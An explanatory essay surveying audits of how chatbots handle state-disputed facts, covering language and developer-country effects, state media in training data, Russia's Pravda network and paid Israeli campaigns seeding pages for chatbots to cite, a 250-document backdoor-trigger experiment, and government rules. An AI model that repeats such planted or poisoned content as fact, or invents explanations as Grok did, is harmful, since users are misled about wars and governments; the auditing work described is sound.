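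Researchers could next give a model different figures from a ministry and an NGO. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, gives invented informants identical track records. Researchers could likewise tell the model that the ministry and the NGO had each been right in 18 of 20 earlier disputes and had equal stakes in this one. If the model still favoured the ministry, it would be favouring governments as such. Researchers could then lower the ministry's record to 10 out of 20. If one of the two figures must be right and past accuracy is a good guide, the ministry's figure would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the NGO's a ratio of 9. A model that started from even odds should then give the NGO's figure a probability of 0.90, and researchers could compare the model's answer with that.

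An experiment could add a court ruling in the NGO's favor, based on the court's own witnesses in one version and entirely on the NGO's report in another. The ruling should give the NGO's claim more support in the first version. A further version could print the ministry's statement twice, to test whether models give the repeated statement more weight than both the NGO and the court.

The prompt should present the statements as search results, since a model might reasonably doubt a user's word about what a ministry said. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* includes both search results and user reports for this reason. Researchers should also test current models that are free to reason, write a full reply or say that they don't know, and should record whether the reply names the source of each figure. They would need to run the test in several languages, because a model may have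 learned to trust different sources from Russian text than from English.

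## What do models say when states dispute a fact?

Laboratory tests use invented facts, but users ask about real disputes, such as who owns Crimea or who shelled a monastery in Ukraine. Researchers who audit models on these questions usually record which side an answer favours, whether it repeats a falsehood, or whether it cites state-aligned media, meaning outlets that a government controls or that lack editorial independence from it.

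These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. Suppose State A did fire the missile that hit the market, and a user asks three models who was responsible.

| Answer | Side it favours | False? | Cites State A's media? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State A fired the missile, though it denies this," with a link to the denial on State A's news agency | State B | No | Yes |
| "A stray air-defence missile from State B hit the market," with a link to a blog | State A | Yes | No |
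| "Each side blames the other," with no link | Neither | No | No |

The last answer passes every test and tells the user almost nothing. The first is the most useful, but an auditor who wanted neutrality or objected to state media would mark it down. A stance score shows which side the wording helps, but a lean is not in itself an error, because an accurate answer will favour whichever side the evidence supports. A citation shows where a curious user may go next. An auditor can tell whether the answer itself would mislead someone only by knowing the facts and comparing the answer with them.

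### The language of the question

A model can take a different line on a war depending on the language of the question. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. Ten statements favoured Russia's side and ten favoured Ukraine's. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 responses. Chupilkin then calculated for each language:

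*balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements*

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a negative number means more agreement with Ukraine's side. Answers in all 112 languages favoured Ukraine's side on balance. The score was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. It was closest to zero, at −27.31, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Answers in Russian were closer to Ukraine's position than to Russia's, but by a much smaller margin than answers in Ukrainian.

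The pattern resembles political divisions between countries. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that, among 41 donors to Ukraine, those that gave more aid for their size tended to have languages with more pro-Ukrainian answers (the correlation between the balance and aid was −0.71). State media in the training text may be one cause, but Chupilkin did not examine that text.

Poor comprehension may explain some of the results for smaller languages. If a model rates the pro-Russian statements at 15 and the pro-Ukrainian ones at 85 in a language it handles well, the balance is −70. If it handles another language poorly and gives less extreme ratings of 35 and 65, the balance is −30, even though it has absorbed no extra propaganda. Poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for Russian or Mandarin, because models have trained on a lot of text in both. Some statements may also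 have changed meaning in translation, since only software checked the translations.

Most of the statements are value judgments. One pair concerns whether Western sanctions on Russia are justified, and another whether a fair peace would leave Crimea with Russia or with Ukraine. The statements closest to factual claims concern Russia's motives and NATO's share of responsibility, which no record could fully settle. The results therefore don't show that a model would name a different culprit for a missile strike when asked in Russian than when asked in Ukrainian.

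An earlier paper, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023), found a similar effect on questions about territory. It introduced BorderLines, a set of questions in 49 languages about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and measured how often a model's answer was the country in control. For GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, the rate was 76.9% in the controlling country's language and 63.2% in the other claimants' languages. Its answer for Crimea was Russia when the question was in Russian and Ukraine when it was in Ukrainian.

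Telling GPT-4 to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper" narrowed the gap to 74.6% against 67.7%, and it then assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. But the same instruction made its answers inconsistent about the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian. GPT-4 had named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, but with the instruction it still named Israel in Hebrew and switched to Syria in Arabic.

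Some of the trouble came from the question itself, because "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could be about control or legal ownership. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, but most countries consider it Ukrainian, so each answer is partly right. A model allowed to write two sentences could state both facts in either language.

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They asked each question 50 times in each side's language. The estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

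The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, it often mentioned 13 Turkish captives whom the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, had killed in a cave.

Steinert and Kazenwadel compared GPT-3.5's death tolls for Israeli strikes with Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes. On average, the model's figures were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, so averaging the two would have been less accurate than taking the lower Hebrew figure. The model had probably attached the tolls of more famous attacks, or running totals for a whole war, to smaller strikes. The Arabic reports matched an academic database of conflict deaths, although that database also relies largely on news reports.

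A smaller check on GPT-4 found the same pattern. Neither test let the model search the web. A current chatbot might do better if it could find a report of the right strike, but a search in Turkish could easily find nothing, because Steinert and Kazenwadel found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

### The developer's country

A model's home country seems to affect its answers in some disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. Eight said that China was violating human rights in Xinjiang and that its position in the South China Sea was unjustified. The ninth, DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, sided with China's government on all five questions about China. Changing the language of the question shifted the models' positions more than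 any other change to the prompt, including adding arguments for the other side.

But a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict which country's account a model will prefer. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models two rival national accounts of historical events without naming the countries behind them. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, preferred the American account to the Soviet one 64% of the time and to the Chinese one 71% of the time. When the researchers labelled the accounts by country, it chose the American account over the Chinese one 14% of the time and usually called the two equally correct. One of the researchers works for Sber AI, part of the company that makes GigaChat. The result could embarrass that company or help anyone in Russia who wants to argue for a more patriotic model.

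*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five older models on four East Asian disputes, including one over the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. A Korean model generally supported Korea. A Chinese model supported China less consistently, and a Japanese model did not clearly favor any side.

The Korean model's published answers also depended heavily on the question format. When it had to choose between two countries, it always chose, and it took Korea's side in 11 of 12 answers about disputes involving Korea. When it could answer freely, 12 of its 16 answers were neutral, evasive or irrelevant. An audit that offers only two options will find more partisanship than a user who asks an open question. Four disputes are also too few to say much about a whole country's models.

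The choice of correct answers matters even more in a benchmark on Taiwan. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions to 17 models in Chinese and English and reported that 15 were inconsistent between the two languages. But in Ko's own results, five models got the same verdict on every question in both languages, so only 12 were inconsistent. The 15 seems to include every model that fell short of a perfect score.

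For 11 of those 12 models, scores in the two languages differed by only one or two points out of ten. DeepSeek Chat had the largest gap, passing five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko reports this as the only statistically significant difference within a single model, with a *p*-value of 0.046, but the test is an approximation that works badly with so few questions. DeepSeek's result changed on four questions, each time from a pass in Chinese to a fail in English. If each change was equally likely to go either way, the probability that all four would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance. Ko suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned its English answers as propaganda for foreigners, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

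Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in what counts as a correct answer. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Phrases such as "One China principle" and "province of China" meant an automatic fail. As written, that rule would fail an answer that accurately quoted Beijing's position and attributed it to Beijing.

Some of the ten questions have plain factual answers. Taiwan's president holds office whatever China says, and a model that can't name the president has failed. But the answer to "Is Taiwan a country?" depends on how you define a country. A legislator in Beijing could write an equally strict test with the opposite answers. The perfect scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini therefore show that their answers met Ko's definition, but they are weaker evidence that the answers were accurate or fair.

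Ko's stake matters less for the models' answers because they are public. Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, stated as fact that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". Even readers who don't share Ko's view of Taiwan can see that this presents one government's claim without attribution.

### False claims that governments spread

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that reporters at the American public radio network ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used 15 stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and that the testers had good evidence were false. The testers wrote two English questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot,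 Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, but Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with a correct answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. By this standard, the chatbots debunked the stories in about three-quarters of 180 answers. In one failure, Meta AI told the user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had not reported this; pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

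The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories for which they appeared, while those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. DuckDuckGo's were in between.

NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all. It judged ordinary search leniently, counting a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots still failed less often than search, while the AI summaries failed more often.

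Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. Anyone with the answers can judge the first claim, but only Google knows how often people ask it such questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources. OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, Anthropic said Claude was designed to note when claims were disputed, and Meta said it had protections at every stage.

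By the time NPR published, the failed questions it had sent to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary, and Google had updated some of its responses. These changes may help people who ask the same questions, but a repeat of the test could show an improvement even if the products handled new falsehoods no better.

NewsGuard's business depends on people worrying about unreliable news, so it would probably have gained more from a worse result. This makes its finding that chatbots mostly resisted the stories somewhat more credible. But every story in the test was false and served Russia, China or Iran. A model would have scored 100% if it dismissed everything those three governments said, including anything true. Dismissing everything Iraq said in 2003 would have meant rejecting its true denial that it had weapons of mass destruction. A fairer test would include true claims from the same governments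 and false ones from the United States and its allies.

### Which sources do the answers cite?

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of responses when researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. The report comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that advocates a hard line against Iran, Russia and China. FDD wants AI companies to rank state media lower and the US government to require this of its suppliers, so a high figure helps its case. But FDD also published its questions, data and list of outlets, so readers can check much of the work themselves.

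The list of state-aligned outlets, which FDD's own experts chose, matters most. Few people would dispute including China Daily or Russia's Pravda network, a group of sites that repackage Kremlin material. But the list also includes Al Jazeera, Singapore's Channel News Asia, several Saudi outlets and Chinese embassies. The memo's summary describes the propaganda as aligned with the interests of American adversaries, which hardly fits Singapore or Saudi Arabia.

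FDD has serious reasons for including Al Jazeera, since Qatar's government provides most of the network's money and members of the ruling family run it. These ties justify caution when Qatar has something to gain, but they are little help in judging whether an Al Jazeera article on Taiwan is accurate, and FDD did not measure accuracy. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source in the study, after Wikipedia and the US Congress website, so leaving it off the list could lower the 57% considerably.

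The percentages are also hard to interpret. FDD says that the models directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time, for a total of 228 citations. But three models answering about 180 questions would give about 540 answers, and 52% of those is about 280, which is more than the total number of citations. FDD therefore probably counted a question whenever at least one model cited Al Jazeera. If it calculated the 57% the same way, the share of individual answers that cited state-aligned media was lower.

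FDD worded about two-thirds of the questions to favour one side. Some of the neutral ones asked for a government's own view, such as China's position on the war in Ukraine or Russia's stated reasons for invading. China's foreign ministry is the best source for China's position, but FDD counts a link to the ministry as a problem even in answers to questions about that position.

FDD argues that the citations contradict the answers. In its example from Gaza, ChatGPT said Israel's military controlled more than 50% of the territory, while the articles it linked to gave figures of 70% and 81%. But the 70% referred to "no-go zones", and the 81% also included areas under displacement orders. An army can order people out of an area it does not control, so all three figures could be right.

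Some of FDD's statements deserve extra weight because they weaken its own argument. It acknowledges that the models' answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite. It also reports that the models cited far fewer state-aligned sources when researchers used the developer interface instead of the chat window. On the Gaza questions, Al Jazeera's share fell from 70% to 45%. FDD reasonably replies that most people use the chat window.

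*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a much lower rate using a narrower definition. It counted only sources attributable to the Russian state. Four chatbots answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and 18% of the 300 responses cited such a source. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Each type made up a third of the test, and a different mix could have changed the overall rate even with the same chatbots.

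The language of the question made little difference here. The chatbots cited Russian state sources in 12 of 60 responses each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. This doesn't contradict the studies of stance, because Maristany de las Casas did not test questions in Russian or Ukrainian. The links also came from a search engine's results, which can be in a different language from the question. For example, ChatGPT cited the same English article in response to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. The article was from RT, a Russian state outlet, and had been reposted by a little-known Azerbaijani site.

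These percentages don't show whether chatbots are worse than the search engines they are replacing. NPR compared the two using other organisations' databases of state outlets, and found that AI answers and ordinary search links mostly cited such outlets at similar rates. FDD names a few questions for which a chatbot cited Pravda or a Hezbollah outlet that did not appear in Google's first 100 results, but these selected examples can't establish a general difference.

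NPR's finding suggests that much of the problem comes from what is freely available on the web. FDD cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles, while state outlets usually welcome these systems.

Citations of state media may still be a warning sign. In NPR's test, they appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR's comparison can't show whether Claude made mistakes because it relied on those outlets or whether a lack of reliable pages caused both the citations and the mistakes.

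### What a neutral tone can hide

Most disputes between a government and its critics do not involve a story that fact-checkers can declare false. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had experts judge how eight free chatbots described 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries. The topics were mostly domestic, such as elections in Egypt and the legacy of Argentina's dictatorship. The experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

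The chatbots did best on neutrality and tone. Balance scores measured whether an answer included the relevant sides and treated them fairly. Country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 for neutrality and from 3.38 to 4.12 for balance. The chatbots were especially weak on balance when answering questions about corruption and historical violence. The scores depend on the experts' judgment and on the chatbot versions available in 2025, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

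The overall score was the average of the four ratings, so it can hide a poor answer. A reply rated 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, and 3 for both accuracy and balance would score 4.0, the same as one rated 4 for everything. The second reply is better for someone trying to find out what a government has done.

Descriptions of West Papua, where Indonesia's security forces face many allegations of abuse, show how this happens. Chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" and conflicts over self-determination, but did not fully convey how many allegations local and specialist reporters had recorded. Such an answer leaves out much of what the government's critics say happened, even though it contains no false statement, takes no side and need not cite state media.

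## Can an interested party change what a model says?

If a model repeats State A's account of the market strike, State A may have worked hard to make that happen, or it may simply have published its account. Researchers can't tell which by auditing the model's answers. To find out whether governments and advocates can change what models say, they have to trace the text a model is trained on and the pages it finds in a search, and ask who regulates the company that develops it.

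### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies of whether governments that control the press also influence models. They began with CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, and searched its Chinese documents for text that the state had written or selected. As samples of such text, they used about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

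About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, shared long runs of words with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The matching documents outnumbered those that matched Chinese Wikipedia articles by 12 to 1. The researchers also report a ratio of 41 to 1, but that figure counts only pages from Wikipedia itself and leaves out copies of its text on other sites.

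Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer that removed those sites would still keep the other 88%, and a model would learn the government's phrasing from pages that may not mention the government.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the second study tested what five OpenAI and Anthropic models had memorised. The researchers gave each model the first half of 1,000 distinctive phrases from the state text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models therefore probably saw such text in training.

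Only the third study changed a model's training. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had seen little Chinese, and further pretrained copies of it on scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media, or general Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but by less, so the scripts account for only part of the shift. The original model had called China an autocracy, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that "China is a democratic country".

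This is causal evidence, but the small model was trained on the state text last, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most. Companies mix such text with trillions of other words, and nobody outside those companies knows how much of the effect remains.

The next two studies looked for signs of state media influence in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. The result was similar when a model judged answers to questions written by real users. The researchers chose the language of each question, so language caused the difference. State media's role is an inference,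 because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ from the rest in other ways.

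The models in these studies were out of date by publication, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes a version with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models had also memorised much more of the state text. Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* accepted the paper, which if anything gives him a reason to play the problem down.

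These findings concern how favourable an answer is, not whether it is accurate. A model that describes a president more kindly in Turkmen than in English might still give the right death toll in both. The researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models. China wrote its scripts for Chinese readers, and the models learned from them incidentally.

Russia's Pravda network seems to be aiming at models, since it publishes far more repetitive material than people are likely to read. In 2025 it published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims, according to *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, an audit for NewsGuard by Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026). Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplies much of the text for training models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the archive contained 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024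 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab, part of an American think tank, expects that propaganda in training data "will almost certainly skew" future models, but its own tests give some reason for doubt. An older Llama model could reproduce almost all of a 2023 article by Russia's RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the web archive Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. But it could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation's site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl had saved pages from a Chinese operation without their text, because its software doesn't run the code that loads the text. Even when a model can reproduce an article, it may still describe it as false.

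DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is probably much harder to change a model's answers about a war that millions of other pages describe.

### Pages written for search

Web search offers a quicker route, since a chatbot may read a page on the day it appears. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false stories from the Pravda network in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and been inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by planting text for them to absorb.

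Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, doubt both the number and the explanation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, several times each, from locations in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, four of which used the site to support a falsehood. Nearly all of these citations came in reply to very specific questions about details that few sources besides Pravda had covered. They therefore blame data voids, which are questions on which few reliable pages exist, so that poor ones fill the search results. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

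The two explanations overlap more than this dispute suggests. Suppose State A announces that its missile hit a drone workshop hidden under the fish stalls. If there was no workshop, reporters had no reason to write about it, so State A has created a void by inventing the story, and its allies can fill the search results with their own pages. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids can be artificial. Their results still suggest that the network has little power over subjects that other people cover well.

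For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Each model repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. This is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because GDI picked the topics for their lack of coverage.

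Claude gave a good answer when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its replies ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. When repeating a claim, Mistral stated it as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude.

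GDI then blocked a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. This cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of 34). The test was too small to rule out a benefit, but GDI promotes such lists as a solution, so its report of a disappointing result is credible.

In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to sources tied to hostile states. Most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, so data voids don't explain why chatbots cite them. Sources tied to hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian and 4.0% of those in Latvian, and they did not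 become more common as the election approached. The way search works in Russian is therefore a likelier cause than a secret campaign. The researchers work for a NATO-accredited centre that studies hostile influence, and it would have been easier for them to present a finding that blamed the Pravda network.

### Borrowed and invented advocates

Some operations exploit the reputations of advocacy groups. In April 2026 Claude told a NewsGuard tester that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. The claim came from a Russian operation that impersonates trusted organisations. Claude cited a Pravda site and an RT article, which put the total at 45 deaths. Searching Human Rights Watch's own website would have been a better check.

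In that audit, Claude repeated Russian falsehoods in three of 20 answers (15%) to typical users' questions. In earlier audits, it had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar questions. One fewer bad answer would have made the new rate 10%, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

A government can also set up its own advocate. The Foundation to Battle Injustice sounds like a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran Russia's Wagner mercenaries, created it, and the European Union has imposed sanctions on it. Demos, a British think tank, studied 3,000 answers from five models about the foundation's claims. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without attribution, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). A model that gives human rights groups extra credit because they criticise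 governments would wrongly extend that credit to this foundation.

A case from Armenia shows how hard it is to prove that a planted story changed an answer. In March 2026, before a parliamentary election, fake videos showed the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested four free chatbots on this story and six other false or misleading narratives, collecting 504 answers in Armenian, Russian and English.

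Neutral questions produced only 12 wrong answers, and 11 of those concerned the celebrities. Questions with a false premise had a slightly lower error rate, 4.2% against 7.2%, perhaps because the premise prompted more cautious answers. When the testers asked a chatbot to play an analyst and argue for the narrative, it produced propaganda 53.3% of the time. This shows how easily someone can use a chatbot to write propaganda, but an ordinary user would not see it without asking for it.

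The fake videos may have led to the 11 answers, but Claude and Gemini named artists other than Mustaine and Filth. Claude's example was the singer Serj Tankian, and Gemini named the musician Arto Tunçboyacıyan and the actress Sati Spivakova. The fact-checkers found no such criticism from any of the three. A chatbot might instead have supplied a likely name on the assumption that some famous artist must have criticised the prime minister. To separate the two explanations, the fact-checkers could have asked the same question about a leader whom nobody had targeted with fake videos.

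The evidence of intent is better. Leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, describe a plan to create tens of thousands of clone websites, according to Hovhannisyan and colleagues. The planners expected the material to reach models and shape their answers.

### Paying for influence

Israel's efforts are on the public record because American law requires firms that do publicity for foreign governments to file their contracts with the Justice Department. In 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. Responsible Statecraft reported that the firm promised in its contract to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed that the targets included ChatGPT and Claude and defended the work as transparent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds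 front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*.

The contract was originally worth $6 million. Sludge (2026) reported that an update in December 2025 raised it to $9 million, and The Intercept (2026) found in a later filing that the firm had received over $15 million. By October 2026 the figure was $46.5 million, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). The money also paid for advertising and mass text messages, so these sums are not the price of influencing chatbots alone.

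In August 2026 the Hanover Institute, a new think tank, published 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as Gaza, genocide and antisemitism. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes the institute as Israel-backed and says it used technology built to get content cited by ChatGPT and similar tools. *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (Novara Media, 2026) reports that many of the titles are questions a user might type, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?", and puts the cost of the campaign at $100,000, or about $800 a report.

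The intent to influence chatbots is well established. Novara is a left-wing outlet hostile to Israel's government, but Wullman writes for ynet, a large Israeli news site, and the plan is in the contractor's own filing. It is less clear whether the plan changed chatbots' answers. YAC News reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have cited the institute's material, which shows that it reached them. To measure its effect, someone would have to ask the same questions with the institute's pages blocked.

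Anyone can look up the contract in the filing, but a chatbot user who reads "according to the Hanover Institute" has no reason to. To that user, the model's attribution makes one party to the conflict look like an outside expert.

Advocates could buy the same service, and at $800 a report many could afford it. An American group campaigning with American money would not have to file its contract as a foreign agent, so the lack of similar documents about domestic groups is weak evidence that they aren't buying the service.

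### Laws and purchasing rules

A government can change what a model says by regulating its developer, without planting any content. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article also bans false information, obscenity and discrimination. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

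China's 2024 technical requirements, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, set numerical limits for both the text a model learns from and the answers it gives. Developers should sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of them. It should refuse no more than 5% of another 500 or more questions that it ought to answer, which include some about China's political system and history, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

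The effect of these rules on a particular answer is hard to measure. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China response than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts, but the two models differ in much more than the laws their makers follow. Still, DeepSeek-R1 favoured China in English as well as Chinese, and state media in Chinese training text should have had less effect on its English answers. This suggests that the company's own choices, made under Chinese law, also matter.

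The United States has used its buying power to try to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

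A memo from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to write these principles into contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents about a model and a way for users to report bad answers. The order says agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

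Unlike China's rules, the order does not restrict what companies offer the public, and a model that followed the truth-seeking principle would handle the market strike well. The danger is that the government would judge compliance, including a model's neutrality on many disputes to which the government is a party. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes. A company that sells one model to everyone might adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract.

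### Owning or running the chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. A federal agency runs it with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, telling users that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome".

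The Associated Press reported that the site began refusing political questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The next day, the site answered the question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

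Outsiders don't know whether an official ordered the change to protect the president. The timing suggests that somebody reacted to the first answers. But the chatbot kept rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, and cited the government's own price statistics. A filter on questions about elections would fit both facts better than a general instruction to agree with Trump. Such a filter would still keep users from hearing an official finding that the president disputes.

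The first answer was possible because officials had published their findings and nobody had removed them. A chatbot limited to government websites depends on officials keeping those pages accurate. If it consulted the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism, it could mislead a parent even if nobody changed its settings.

The owner of a private chatbot has similar power. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X, which briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025. When the account returned, Grok's replies to users attributed the suspension to its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Many people repeated this as fact, but Grok also gave other explanations. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason.

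Musk has an obvious stake in that denial. But Grok's explanation is hardly evidence, because a model has no information about why a company suspended its account unless someone provides it. The cause of the suspension is not well documented, though the suspension itself is. Grok had also cited the International Court of Justice to support its statement about genocide, although the court had made no such finding.

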